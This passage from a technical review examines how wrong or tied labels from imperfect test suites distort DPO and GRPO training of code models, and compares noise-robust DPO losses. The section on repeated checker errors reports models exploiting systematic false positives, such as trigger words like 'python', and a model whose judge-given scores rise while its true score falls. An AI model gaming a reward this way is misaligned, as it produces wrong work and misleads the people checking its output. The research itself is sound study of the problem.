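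To test whether the function labels locate real faults, the researchers replaced the functions labeled bad in failing programs with correct versions. This repaired 74.9% of the programs, compared with 32.9% when they replaced the same number of randomly chosen functions and 1.2% when they replaced functions labeled good. The function tests also caught 92.6% of the 27,958 small faults the researchers inserted into correct functions.

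They added the function labels to KTO and trained Qwen2.5-Coder-3B-Instruct with three random seeds. Compared with ordinary KTO, this raised the average score from 11.3% to 12.8% on the hard part of BigCodeBench and from 10.9% to 12.3% on LiveCodeBench. Both gains appeared with every seed, but the BigCodeBench gain is only about two problems out of 148. On the other five benchmarks, the averages differed by at most 0.2 points. In a single run where they ignored labels on which the two levels disagreed, most of the gain disappeared.

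Function tests also did better than a language model's judgment. GPT-5.4 mini, which was given each function and its tests but did not run them, agreed with the test results on 94.1% of failing functions but only 52.2% of passing ones. Training on its labels lowered the score on the hard part of BigCodeBench by about a quarter, to below that of ordinary KTO.

The method needs a correct solution and a working test suite for every problem, so it cannot help when the same model writes both the programs and the tests. It also loses many harder problems. When the problem asked for a function, the rewritten solution still passed the original tests on 89% of APPS problems but only 44% of TACO problems.

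## What wrong pairs do to DPO

Whatever rule a pipeline uses to choose pairs, some will be reversed and many more will be tied. DPO gives all pairs the same weight at first, but as the model learns, the reversed pairs end up with the largest weights.

### Why a reversed pair pulls so hard

Let m be the margin of one pair. The loss for that pair is −log σ(m), and its slope with respect to m is −σ(−m). The margin is β times the difference between two log probabilities, apart from a constant that comes from the reference model. The gradient with respect to the model's parameters is therefore

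∇ loss = −β σ(−m) [ ∇ log π(y⁺|x) − ∇ log π(y⁻|x) ]

The factor σ(−m) is the weight described earlier.

In the median example, one kind of reversed pair ranks the program that mishandles even-length lists above the correct program that prints 2.0. If other pairs have already trained the model to average the two middle values, this pair might have a margin of −3, while a typical correctly labeled pair has a margin of 3. The reversed pair would then have a weight of 0.95, about 20 times the correct pair's weight of 0.05. In general, a reversed pair with margin −m has exp(m) times the weight of a correct pair with margin m.

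The gradient from a wrong pair fades only when the model ranks the two programs in the labeled order. By then the model has either memorized the pair or learned a more general rule, such as avoiding averages, which would hurt it on other problems.

Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ROPO*, call this weighting risky because it can amplify wrong labels. But it is useful when the label is right and the model is wrong. A correctly labeled pair of a correct program and one with a subtle bug may also start with a negative margin, and the formula treats it the same way as a mislabeled pair.

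### The best margin when labels flip at random

Suppose a dataset contains very many copies of the same pair, one program is certainly better, and a random fraction e of the labels is flipped. If m is now the margin in favor of the better program, the average loss is

−(1 − e) log σ(m) − e log σ(−m)

Its slope is zero when (1 − e) σ(−m) = e σ(m), which means that the pull of the correct labels equals the pull of the flipped ones. Since σ(m)/σ(−m) = exp(m), the best margin is

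m = log( (1 − e) / e )

A margin of m means that the better program has become exp(m/β) times as likely relative to the worse one. The last column of the table gives this factor for β = 0.1, a common setting:

| Labels flipped | Best margin | Gain of the better program over the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.6 | 9 × 10¹⁹ |
| 10% | 2.2 | 3.5 billion |
| 20% | 1.4 | 1 million |
| 30% | 0.85 | 4,800 |
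| 40% | 0.41 | 58 |
| 50% | 0 | 1 (no change) |

The factors are so large because they apply to whole programs. If each program has 200 tokens (short pieces of text), the model reaches a factor of 3.5 billion by making each token of the better program about 6% more likely and each token of the worse one about 5% less likely.

With no flipped labels, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so there is no best margin. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) links this to over-optimization, where the margin keeps growing but the answers do not improve. In this ideal setting, a few random flips would do little harm, because they weaken the preference for the better program but do not reverse it until they reach half of the labels.

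Theorem 3.2 in *ROPO* gives the general form. Let P be the true chance that a judge prefers the first answer, and let η be the chance that a label is flipped, with η below ½. The probability that DPO learns at its optimum is

P + (1 − 2P) η

If P = 1, the learned probability is 1 − η, which corresponds to the margin above. Flips change the learned probability by 2η|P − ½|, so they have the largest effect when the true preference is clearest. With 10% flips, a certain preference falls from 100% to 90%, while a 60% preference only falls to 58%. The preference for a correct program over an incorrect one is certain, while chat preferences are often closer to 60%.

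For code, if the errors are random, the best margin is the natural log of the ratio of correctly ordered pairs to reversed ones. The suite that passes 95% of correct programs and 10% of wrong ones gives 171 correctly ordered pairs for every reversed one, so the best margin is 5.1. The median suite gives three for every reversed one, so the best margin is 1.1. In the StarCoder2 pairs that Liu and colleagues measured, the best margin would be 1.8 with ordinary selection and 3.1 with DSTC.

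### Why a finite dataset is worse than the ideal

In real datasets, each pair usually has only one label. If that label is wrong, only other pairs can counteract its effect on training, and only to the extent that they resemble the mislabeled pair.

In the first epoch, every pair is new, so the model mostly learns patterns that many pairs share, and the result can be close to the ideal. In later epochs, the model sees the same pairs again and can also memorize individual pairs.

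Suppose 10% of the labels are flipped and the first pass ends at the best margin, with correctly labeled pairs at 2.2 and reversed pairs at −2.2. Each correct pair then has a weight of 0.1 and each reversed pair a weight of 0.9. Because there are nine times as many correct pairs, the two groups have equal total weight, even though the reversed pairs are only a tenth of the data. If each pair's margin then moved independently, the reversed pairs would rise from −2.2 to 0 while the correct pairs rose from 2.2 to 2.5, so much of the extra training would go into memorizing errors.

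Training on CodeDPO's pairs with randomly assigned preference labels cut Phi-2's HumanEval score by more than half. In theory, the model should not have changed, because the best margin is 0 when 50% of the labels are flipped. Memorization is one likely cause of the drop.

Another possible cause is that DPO can lower the probability of both answers, because the loss depends only on the difference between them. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* reports that both probabilities fell while the gap between them grew. It argues that this does not always matter for open-ended text, but treats code generation and mathematics as exceptions. A correct program has little room for variation, so making it less likely can directly reduce accuracy.

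The preference a model learns through DPO can be narrow. In the same work, researchers trained a model on pairs of everyday plans, one written by a person and the other by Google's PaLM 2-L model. After DPO, the model ranked new such pairs correctly 94.0% of the time. Accuracy fell to 61.6% when a GPT-4 plan replaced the human one, and to 66.3% when a GPT-3.5 plan did. The model may have learned partly to recognize who wrote a plan. Code pairs carry a similar risk if the chosen and rejected programs differ consistently in length or style.

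A reversed pair should have a high loss before the model memorizes it, which suggests a way to find it. Liang and colleagues calculate when this works for two pairs, one correctly labeled and one flipped. Let P₁ and P₂ be the true chances that a judge would prefer the better answer in each. If the model's preference probabilities are within δ of the DPO optimum, the correctly labeled pair is sure to have the lower loss only if

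δ < (1 − 2η)/2 × (P₁ + P₂ − 1)

When 30% of labels are flipped and both true preferences are 60%, δ must be below 4 percentage points, which is hard to reach partway through training. If both true preferences are certain, the limit rises to 20 points, or to 40 if only 10% of labels are flipped. Randomly reversed code pairs should therefore be easier to find than wrong chat labels. The calculation does not cover systematic errors, which the model learns as patterns, so their losses may not stand out.

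### Tied pairs push in one direction

Random labels on tied pairs would ideally cancel out, and labels from a flaky test come close to this. A repeatable test suite produces the same label for a given pair every time, so its labels may not cancel out.

In the median example, nine of the 24 possible pairs contain two wrong programs. In each of these pairs, the chosen program sorts the list but mishandles even lengths, and the rejected program never sorts. No pair favors the opposite order, so the fraction of flipped labels is zero and there is no limit on the margin. Training on these pairs favors sorting, which a median function should do, but it also makes the rest of the chosen program more likely, including its bug.

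The pairs also don't separate this bug from correct code. Each of the six passing programs is chosen in four pairs, whether or not it is correct, and no pair compares two passing programs. At most, training can remove the programs that fail. If the passing programs keep their relative frequencies, the share of programs that pass rises from 60% to 100%, but the share that are correct rises only from 40% to 50%.

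In general, the limit is the precision c, which in the first illustration was 70% at a solve rate of 20% and 16% at a solve rate of 2%. Both limits are far above the starting solve rates, so training on these pairs can still help a great deal, but more pairs from the same test suite will not raise the limit.

This calculation treats each problem separately. What a model learns from one problem also affects others, so the most harmful ties are probably those that repeat the same mistake across many problems. For example, a slow brute-force program passes a test suite that has only small inputs, while a fast program with a small bug fails it. If the problem requires speed, both programs are wrong, but the label always favors brute force. Thousands of such pairs could teach a model to avoid efficient algorithms.

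Ties between two correct programs work the same way. The test may always favor one output format or one wording of an error message. This reduces accuracy less than favoring a bug does, but every such pair makes a correct program less likely.

Pairs with only a weak preference can still be useful. In one of the planning experiments, the researchers removed the pairs on which the labeling model was at least 80% sure, which left about 30,000 of 60,000 pairs. DPO then produced plans that beat PaLM 2-L's 84.8% of the time, compared with 83.2% when it used all the pairs. However, the same model labeled the pairs and judged the results. Pairs of equally wrong programs could look just as helpful if developers evaluated the trained model with the same weak tests used to label the pairs.

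### Experiments that flip DPO labels

The studies that add label noise to DPO data mostly concern chat and other everyday text. In the planning task, DPO without added noise raised the win rate of PaLM 2-XS, a small model, against PaLM 2-L from 47.7% to 83.2% on 861 test goals. The researchers also trained the small model on data whose labels they had flipped with a probability of 10%, 20% or 30%. They report that the flips often hurt DPO, but they ran each setting only once.

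Even the labels without added flips were imperfect. They came from a language model that agreed with human judges on 81.3% of the plans in a separate check, so the nominal noise rates are probably too low by human standards.

Liang and colleagues cite estimates that 20–40% of preference labels are wrong or ambiguous in various settings, and an experiment in which a 10% increase in the noise rate could lower DPO's win rate by 30%. *Triple Preference Optimization* (Saeidi, Verma and colleagues, 2024) also describes DPO as highly sensitive to errors in the judgments. That work used Llama 3 and Mistral models and chat responses scored by GPT-4 or a reward model.

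These findings fit the expectation that finite datasets behave worse than the ideal, but the size of the effects is weak evidence about code, because chat judges often have only a slight preference and the experiments flip labels at random, whereas test errors depend on the program. Plain DPO on StarCoder2's self-tested pairs did lower its HumanEval score, but that result does not separate the effect of wrong labels from the other effects of training.

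### Random errors in online reinforcement learning

The most careful noise experiments on code use online reinforcement learning, in which the model keeps writing new programs during training. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B with GRPO on 374 MBPP problems with three tests each. The reward was the share of tests a program passed. With a set probability, they flipped every test result for a whole group of attempts, redrawing the noise each time a problem came up.

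On 90 validation problems, scored with the true test results, clean training raised the average reward from 0.487 to 0.890. With 5% to 20% noise, the final score was within one percentage point of the clean result. The loss was 1.4 points at 25% noise and 2.0 points at 30%, and performance dropped substantially at 40% and above. The uncertainty is larger than the small losses, since the 95% interval at 20% noise runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

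GRPO compares each attempt with the rest of its group, so flipping all the results in a group exactly reverses the training signal. With a flip probability of f, the average signal is (1 − 2f) times the clean one. At 20% noise, it still points in the right direction but has 60% of its strength. GRPO also limits the size of each update, so the actual training steps do not simply shrink by the same factor.

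Real test errors affect individual programs rather than whole groups. When Plesner and colleagues flipped 10% of the individual programs' results, the best score was 0.864, compared with 0.900 for clean training and 0.891 when they flipped whole groups. Flipping 10% of the individual test results gave 0.854. GLM4 9B showed a similar pattern. Most of these comparisons have only one or two runs, but they suggest that the losses in the main experiment were small partly because the noise was mild.

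Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived how random errors should affect GRPO. With p, a and b defined as before, and s as the standard deviation of the pass-or-fail rewards, the solve rate in their simplest model changes at a speed proportional to

(a − b) / s × p² (1 − p)²

Every factor except a − b (Youden's index) is positive, so the sign of the index determines whether the solve rate rises towards 100% or falls towards zero. More noise slows this change but does not alter the final solve rate unless it flips the sign.

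The formula also shows why learning is slow on hard problems. If the test suite passes 95% of correct programs and 10% of wrong ones, the model's solve rate rises about 48 times as fast when it is at 20% as when it is at 2%. If the model never solves the problem, its solve rate doesn't change, because there is no correct program to reinforce.

Gupta and Joshi added synthetic noise to a Python task and trained Qwen2.5-3B for two epochs. As predicted, accuracy on separate validation problems improved when a − b was positive and declined when it was negative. The noise still lowered the accuracy reached within this limited training. The score was 20.8 with clean training. With a − b at 0.3, it was 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives.

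The prediction that the solve rate approaches 100% is compatible with the limit of c for tied pairs because the two results assume different test errors. In Rad and colleagues' analysis, every wrong program has the same chance of passing, independently on each attempt, so correct code eventually displaces every bug. A repeatable suite, however, passes some bugs every time. A program with such a bug passes at least as often as a correct one, so the test results don't train the model to avoid it.

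### Errors that repeat

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared random and systematic errors directly. Their task was adding and subtracting decimal numbers, not writing code, which let them check every answer exactly. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B with an online method similar to GRPO and built specific errors into the checker:

| Checker's error | Effect on training |
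|---|---|
| Random false positives or false negatives | Slower, but usually a similar final score |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Slower, but a similar final score |
| Rejects every answer in English | Much slower at first, then improves |
| Accepts wrong answers that are close to the right one | Stalls below the clean score |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Stalls below the clean score |
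| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Collapses |

The models could learn to avoid systematic false negatives, as when Qwen switched to Chinese because the checker rejected English. But systematic false positives rewarded the wrong behavior, and the models learned to produce more of it. When the checker accepted near misses, the false positive rate rose to almost 100% by about step 50. Nearly every answer then received the same reward, so the models had little left to learn from.

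The two trigger words had different effects because answers with "Certainly" still contained ordinary reasoning, while answers with "python" contained code that the model could not run, followed by a made-up result. Gupta and Joshi report accuracy of 85.6% with a clean checker, 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python".

The initial error rate poorly predicted how much the errors harmed training. When Egashira and colleagues accepted near misses on only one side of the correct answer, the checker made fewer errors but training went worse. The models probably learned from these one-sided errors to guess consistently too high or too low.

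There is less direct evidence for code. In one experiment, Plesner and colleagues replaced the tests with a language model that predicted whether each test would pass. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the trained model's true score peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the scores the judge gave it kept rising. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the true score reached 0.871. Each result comes from a single run, and the two judges differed in the number and type of their errors.

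In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) tested the effect of a real test suite's errors by training Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on 250 MBPP tasks. The model was rewarded for passing either the original three or so tests per task or about 105 extra ones. Zhang used five random seeds and specified the main analysis in advance. The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 percentage points. But on separate tasks, the models trained with stronger tests scored only 0.20 points higher, and a true advantage of more than 0.75 points is unlikely.

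Several details help explain this small difference. An audit found that only 48% of the 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the extra tests were truly wrong. The untrained model already wrote the same kinds of wrong program, and they did not become more common during training. A bug specific to one task may also do little harm on others. The main comparison covered 400 training steps, and a continuation to 800 steps also found no increase in rewarded false positives. But the trained models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and a stronger model or much longer training could give a different result.

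Gupta and Joshi reconcile these findings by asking whether a model can learn to trigger the error. Random errors mostly slow learning. False positives that the model can trigger at will cause stalls or collapse, and repeated errors tied to particular problems cause limited or gradual losses. One of the mathematics studies they review used the model's own wrong answers as reference answers, which is close to using generated tests that share the model's misreading. Average accuracy on five benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong and by 9.8 points when all were wrong.

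The survey's evidence is narrow. Of the 46 studies that train a model, 44 use one from the Qwen family, and most tasks are mathematical.

### Why stored pairs may behave differently

The mild results for random noise depend on redrawing the errors each time the model sees a problem. If a model sees a problem ten times and each new verdict has a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that most of them are wrong is about 0.015%. If the pipeline instead stores one verdict and reuses it for ten epochs, 10% of the problems have the wrong verdict all ten times. DPO also gives a pair more weight when the model disagrees with its label, whereas GRPO bases its signal on how an attempt's reward compares with the rest of its group.

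Online training can also correct a bad habit, because the model keeps writing programs with that habit and the tests may reject some of those programs. DPO never runs the programs that the model would write after the first few updates, so a habit learned from wrong pairs can persist unnoticed.

Stored pairs are safer in one respect, because the number of wrong labels cannot grow during a single round of DPO. In the arithmetic experiment, the false positive rate rose because the model wrote more and more of what the checker wrongly accepted. The risk returns if the pipeline samples new programs from the trained model, labels them with the same tests and trains again.

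None of the studies described here starts from code pairs with verified labels, adds test errors at known rates and trains with DPO. CodeDPO's random ordering comes closest, but it gives only one extreme noise level and does not separate reversed pairs from ties. A more informative experiment would train on equally large sets of pairs from the same problems:

- Pairs in the right order.
- The same pairs with 10% reversed at random.
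- Pairs in the right order mixed with ties between wrong programs, labeled by a weak suite.
- The same mixture with random labels on the ties.

Comparing the last two sets would show how much of the harm comes from the suite's consistent bias toward certain bugs. Training on each set for one epoch and for several, with a few random seeds, would show how much comes from memorization.

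## DPO losses that allow for label errors

Plain DPO gives the most weight to pairs that the model ranks opposite to their labels, even when the label is wrong. Several newer losses change these weights. All of them come from research on chat and other everyday text, so their assumptions about errors need checking before anyone uses these losses with labels made by tests.

In the formulas below, m is the margin and L(m) = −log σ(m) is the plain DPO loss for one pair. L(−m) is the loss for the same pair with its label reversed.

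### Label smoothing and robust DPO

The oldest of these losses is conservative DPO (cDPO), which Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, credit to Eric Mitchell, one of DPO's developers. It assumes that every label has the same chance e of being reversed, and it mixes the two losses accordingly:

cDPO loss = (1 − e) L(m) + e L(−m)

Label smoothing changes the weight of a pair to σ(−m) − e, which is zero when the margin m is log((1 − e)/e), or about 2.2 for e = 0.1. Above that value the weight is negative, so training reduces the margin. This limit applies to every pair, whether its label is right or wrong.

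cDPO helps by stopping the model from memorizing individual pairs with ever larger margins, but its smoothing doesn't correct reversed labels. If 10% of the labels are reversed, cDPO with 10% smoothing gives the better program an average target of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%, so the best margin is 1.5. Plain DPO on the same labels would reach 2.2.

Chowdhury and colleagues propose robust DPO (rDPO), which makes the same assumption but subtracts the expected effect of the flips:

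rDPO loss = [ (1 − e) L(m) − e L(−m) ] / (1 − 2e)

The weight is σ(−m) + e/(1 − 2e), so it is always larger than plain DPO's. The table compares the losses on one pair with e = 0.1, first when the model's ranking matches the label (m = 2) and then when it is reversed (m = −2).

| | Loss, agrees | Loss, disagrees | Weight, agrees | Weight, disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 0.127 | 2.127 | 0.119 | 0.881 |
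| cDPO | 0.327 | 1.927 | 0.019 | 0.781 |
| rDPO | −0.123 | 2.377 | 0.244 | 1.006 |

If the model ranks this pair correctly and the label is wrong 10% of the time, the average rDPO loss is 0.9 × (−0.123) + 0.1 × 2.377 = 0.127. This equals the plain DPO loss with a correct label, so the effects of wrong labels cancel out over many labels.

Neither loss helps much with a single doubtful pair. rDPO gives a reversed label more weight than plain DPO does, and relies on giving correct labels more weight too. Under cDPO, the disagreeing pair has 41 times the weight of the agreeing one, compared with 7 times under plain DPO, because subtracting 0.1 removes most of the smaller weight.

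The cancellation in rDPO also requires many labels on similar pairs, but each stored pair has only one label. The pair's rDPO loss falls without limit as the margin grows, because the weight never drops below 0.125, so repeated epochs could make memorization worse. For a simplified class of models, Chowdhury and colleagues calculate that rDPO needs about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many pairs as plain DPO with clean labels, or 1.6 times as many at 10% flips and 25 times as many at 40%.

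### Giving less weight to doubtful pairs

ROPO and Dr. DPO don't need a flip rate. They assume that a label is doubtful if the model strongly contradicts it.

Liang and colleagues add a second term to the DPO loss:

ROPO loss = 4α/(1 + α)² × [ L(m) + α σ(−m) ]

The added σ(−m) stays between 0 and 1, so a badly contradicted label can increase it only by a limited amount. L(m) is still unbounded, but it is the smaller part of the loss for most pairs because α is 14 in the main experiments. The weight peaks at 1 near a margin of zero and falls towards 0.25 as the contradiction grows.

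ROPO also filters the data. Partway through training, it drops the pairs with the largest losses (the top 20% in the main experiments), trains on the rest, and repeats. With Llama-2-7B on a summarization dataset, 60% of the dropped pairs had artificially flipped labels, compared with about 34% when the researchers used the plain DPO loss to choose which pairs to drop.

ROPO replaces the data it drops by sampling new answers and labeling them as worse than the stored ones. This would be unsafe for code, because a new program may be correct when both stored programs are wrong. A code pipeline should test the new programs or skip this step.

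Dr. DPO, which Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, introduced, compares each pair with the others in the batch:

Dr. DPO loss = −β′ log( average of σ(m)^(1/β′) )

A smaller β′ down-weights contradicted labels more strongly. At the default β′ = 1, a pair's weight is σ(m) σ(−m) divided by the batch average of σ(m). Pairs at m = 2 and m = −2 then have equal weights, and a pair at m = −5 has almost no weight.

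Both methods can also reduce what the model learns from a correct label on a hard pair, such as a correct program and one with a subtle bug.

### Estimating the error of each pair

Two more recent losses try to judge each pair separately. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, call theirs FA-DPO, for flipping-aware DPO. It gives each pair its own flip chance eₓ:

FA-DPO loss = −log[ (1 − eₓ) σ(m) + eₓ σ(−m) ]

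A small logistic model predicts eₓ from the average and difference of the two answers' lengths, and from similar features of their probabilities and implicit rewards. Training alternates between this model and the language model. A pair has no effect if eₓ is 0.5, and its effect is reversed if eₓ is above 0.5.

Fixing eₓ at 0.1 makes the weights comparable with those of the two previous methods. For Dr. DPO, the example assumes that the other nine pairs in a batch of ten have a margin of 2, so the batch average differs slightly between the columns.

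| | m = 2 | m = −2 | m = −5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| ROPO, α = 14 | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.27 |
| Dr. DPO, β′ = 1 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| FA-DPO, eₓ = 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.05 |

Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, add the possibility of a tie. Their method, posterior label correction, converts each margin to a standard score z by subtracting a running average of the margins and dividing by their running standard deviation. A high z counts as evidence that the label is right ("clean"), a low z that it is flipped, and a z near zero that the pair is tied. These three possibilities get weights that add up to 1, and the weights combine three losses:

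- Clean: L(m), which supports the label.
- Flipped: L(−m), which supports the opposite order.
- Tied: log(1 + exp(|m|)), which is smallest when the margin is zero.

Training starts with plain DPO and phases in the correction later, mainly for pairs where one possibility clearly dominates.

The weakness is that z measures a pair's margin relative to the average. If the average margin is 3 with a standard deviation of 1, a pair with a margin of 1 has a z of −2 and looks flipped, although the model agrees with its label. When Cho and colleagues flipped 5% of the labels, the flipped state received 26.5% of the total weight. Some of the difference may reflect errors already in the data, but the researchers caution that the weights are not calibrated probabilities.

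*Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) describes another approach, which learns a weight for each pair through a second, outer optimization problem.

### What the experiments found

The main experiments in these papers trained on movie reviews, chat answers and summaries, not on programs labeled by tests. In the table, "new loss" means ROPO for Liang and colleagues, Dr. DPO for Wu and colleagues and FA-DPO for Xu and colleagues. The first row gives the average score from a sentiment model, and the others give win rates judged by a language model. The win rates are measured against answers that differ between studies, so only scores in the same row are comparable.

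| Study, model and data | Flips | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | New loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chowdhury and colleagues, GPT-2 large, movie reviews | 40% | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.99 | – |
| Liang and colleagues, Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback chat | 0% | 90.6 | 76.3 | 87.0 | 91.1 |
| Same | 20% | 86.2 | 63.6 | 84.5 | 88.6 |
| Same | 40% | 82.7 | 58.9 | 83.2 | 87.7 |
| Liang and colleagues, Llama-2-7B, summaries | 40% | 35.2 | 43.0 | 46.0 | 79.2 |
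| Wu and colleagues, Pythia-2.8B, Anthropic chat data | 0% | 54.4 | 51.5 | 52.2 | 56.7 |
| Same | 40% | 49.0 | 45.7 | 53.5 | 61.7 |
| Xu and colleagues, Pythia-1B, UltraFeedback chat | 0% | 67.0 | 66.7 | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| Same | 20% | 56.4 | 66.1 | 54.9 | 66.9 |
| Same | 40% | 64.4 | 67.1 | 57.8 | 69.8 |

The results for cDPO conflict. Chowdhury and colleagues and Wu and colleagues both found that it did worse than plain DPO. Liang and colleagues found it worse at every noise level on all three of their datasets with Mistral-7B, but sometimes better with Llama-2-7B. Xu and colleagues found that it had a higher win rate than plain DPO at every flip rate from 10% to 40% with Pythia-1B, but with two larger models it had only a small lead at 20% and none at 40%. One possible reason is that limiting the margin keeps the model closer to its starting point, which would help where plain DPO moves the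 model too far and hurt where plain DPO has not yet moved it far enough.

rDPO's results are also inconsistent. Its near-perfect score on movie reviews came from a favorable test. The researchers had removed pairs with nearly equal sentiment scores, flipped the rest at random, and trained for fewer than two passes over the data. In the study by Xu and colleagues, the chance of a flip depended on the pair. With Pythia-1B, rDPO did worse than plain DPO on UltraFeedback but much better on flipped labels from a second chat dataset, with a win rate of 54.1% against 26.9% at 40% flips.

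The new losses did best in the papers that introduced them, which is common and calls for some caution. Dr. DPO's win rate was higher with 40% of the labels flipped than with none, so either the measurement was quite noisy or the original setup was far from optimal. Xu and colleagues generated their flips with a logistic model of the same form as the one FA-DPO fits, though the match wasn't perfect because they restricted FA-DPO to the length features.

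In a separate comparison using Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback with 40% of the labels flipped, ROPO's new loss alone raised the win rate from 82.7% to 86.3%, and adding the filter raised it to 88.1%. The loss therefore contributed about twice as much as the filter in this comparison, although Liang and colleagues call the filter the most effective part of ROPO.

Cho and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on chat pairs after flipping some of the preference labels, and compared its answers with those of a plain DPO model trained without the added flips. PLC-DPO won 66.9% of the comparisons at 5% flips, 65.6% at 10%, 71.3% at 20% and 61.9% at 30%. ROPO came second with 55–65%. The test had only about 80 prompts, so a single prompt can change the win rate by more than a percentage point.

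The PLC-DPO study also replaced up to 30% of the pairs with ties, which no other study in the table did. PLC-DPO's lead over plain DPO trained on the same pairs grew from 8.3 to 18.5 points. In a separate test on ordinary data, removing the tied state lowered performance by only 1.4 points on average, compared with 7.4 for removing the flipped state.

### How well the assumptions fit test-made labels

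A single flip rate describes random failures reasonably well. If a flaky test or a busy machine occasionally swaps the results of a correct and a wrong program, the resulting error is much like a flipped label in chat data. But reversed pairs are usually a small part of the problem, and a flip rate doesn't apply to tied pairs, which have no correct order to reverse.

A repeatable test suite also labels ties consistently, whereas in chat data the label may point either way. The model soon learns the suite's labels and the margin becomes large and positive, so PLC-DPO would class the pairs as clean. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that the margin can mislead when the trained model and the reference share systematic errors.

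Reweighting may even strengthen such errors. Suppose most pairs favor median functions that mishandle lists of even length, and a few pairs from a better test suite favor correct ones. After some training, the model would prefer the faulty function even in the few correctly labeled pairs. ROPO's filter would then tend to remove those pairs, and Dr. DPO would give them little weight.

A separate error rate for each problem fits better, because the share of ties depends heavily on how often the model solves the problem. In the first illustration, only 0.6% of the pairs with a real difference were reversed, whatever the solve rate. But if each tie counts as half right, the label has an 84% chance of being right at a solve rate of 20% and a 58% chance at a solve rate of 2%. With the corresponding error rates of 16% and 42%, cDPO would limit the margin to about 1.7 on the easier problem and 0.3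 on the harder one. With a single error rate of 10%, the limit would be 2.2 on both.

This only weakens the preference for the favored bug, and none of the studies in the table tested it. *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025) presents DPO-PRO, a method that can use such values directly. For each pair, it takes a probability q that the label is right and assumes that the true value may differ from q by up to √(ρ q(1 − q)), where ρ sets how cautious the method is. Training then uses the value in this range that makes the loss largest. With ρ = 0.1, the range for the harder problem runs from 42% to 74%. Because this range includes 50%, the best margin is zero and the model learns no preference. On the easier problem, the best margin is about 1.0.

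### Estimating the flip rate

For random failures, the pipeline can run both programs of each pair a second time on the same suite. It keeps the pairs in which exactly one program passes in each run and counts the share D whose order changes. If each run independently reverses the true order with chance e, then D = 2e(1 − e), which gives

e = (1 − √(1 − 2D)) / 2

If the order changes in 5% of these pairs, e is about 2.6%. Pairs in which both programs pass or both fail on the second run are too unstable to use. Reruns cannot detect systematic errors, because a suite that always passes the same bug gives D = 0.

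A stronger test suite can reveal some label errors. Suppose a developer runs one on 300 randomly chosen pairs and finds 196 in the right order, 4 reversed and 100 tied. Excluding ties, the flip rate is 4 out of 200, or 2%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.5% to 5%. The ties need a separate estimate.

Few problems have enough pairs for their own count. The alternative is to estimate the suite's true positive rate a and false positive rate b for groups of similar problems, and then calculate

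e = b(1 − a) / ( a(1 − b) + b(1 − a) )

The solve rate p determines the share of ties and can be computed from the share q of samples that pass, as p = (q − b)/(a − b). With only eight samples per problem, q is a very rough estimate, so it is safer to pool problems here too.

Chowdhury and colleagues instead tuned the rate on held-out chat data and chose 0.1 from four values between 0.1 and 0.4. For code, this works only if the held-out pairs have trustworthy labels. Otherwise, tuning selects the rate that best reproduces the test suite's labeling errors.

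Copying an error rate from chat research can also go wrong. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 5% to 20% as the range for most human annotation. In the first illustration, the true rate was 0.6%. With an assumed rate of 10%, cDPO would limit the average margin to 2.1 instead of 5.1, which is still a strong preference for the correct program. With the same assumed rate, rDPO would subtract far more flips than exist. The average weight on correctly ordering the pair would then never fall below about 0.12, so training would increase the margin indefinitely.

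Underestimating the flip rate is less dangerous for rDPO. If 10% of the labels are flipped and the developer assumes 5%, the best margin is 2.8, so the loss corrects only part of the error. Liang and colleagues point out that rDPO fully cancels the noise only if the assumed rate is exactly right.

Protection against label errors can also reduce performance when the labels are clean. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that, on a public health task without added noise, plain DPO scored 55.0, Dr. DPO 40.0 and DPO-PRO 35.3. At a low noise setting, the order reversed, with plain DPO at 45.0, Dr. DPO at 54.8 and DPO-PRO at 63.9. A developer who has already removed most reversed pairs may therefore do better with plain DPO.

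### The likelihood term on chosen programs

In CodeDPO, Zhang and colleagues add a likelihood term to DPO, which directly raises the probability of the chosen program. The usual form is

loss = L(m) − λ log π(y⁺|x)

where λ sets the strength of the term. With a correct chosen program, the term is clearly useful, because DPO alone can make both programs less likely.

If the chosen program is wrong, the likelihood term keeps training the model to imitate the bug, even as the margin grows. Suppose β is 0.1, λ is 1, and the likelihood term is averaged over a program of 200 tokens. DPO raises the log probability of the chosen program with a strength that falls from 0.05 at the start to 0.0007 once the margin reaches 5. The likelihood term's strength stays at 0.005, so it is weaker than DPO at first but about seven times stronger by then.

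The harm this term does depends on how many chosen programs are wrong, not on how many pairs are reversed. In the first illustration, 30% of the chosen programs were wrong at a solve rate of 20%, although hardly any pairs were reversed. None of the robust losses corrects this harm, because they change only the comparison between the two programs.

An experiment by Saeidi and colleagues shows that the term can help when its target is reliable. Their method applies it to a separate "gold" answer, which they left clean while corrupting 50% or 100% of the preference pairs. At 100%, the DPO model's scores fell to zero on a mathematics benchmark and a chat benchmark, while their model still performed acceptably.

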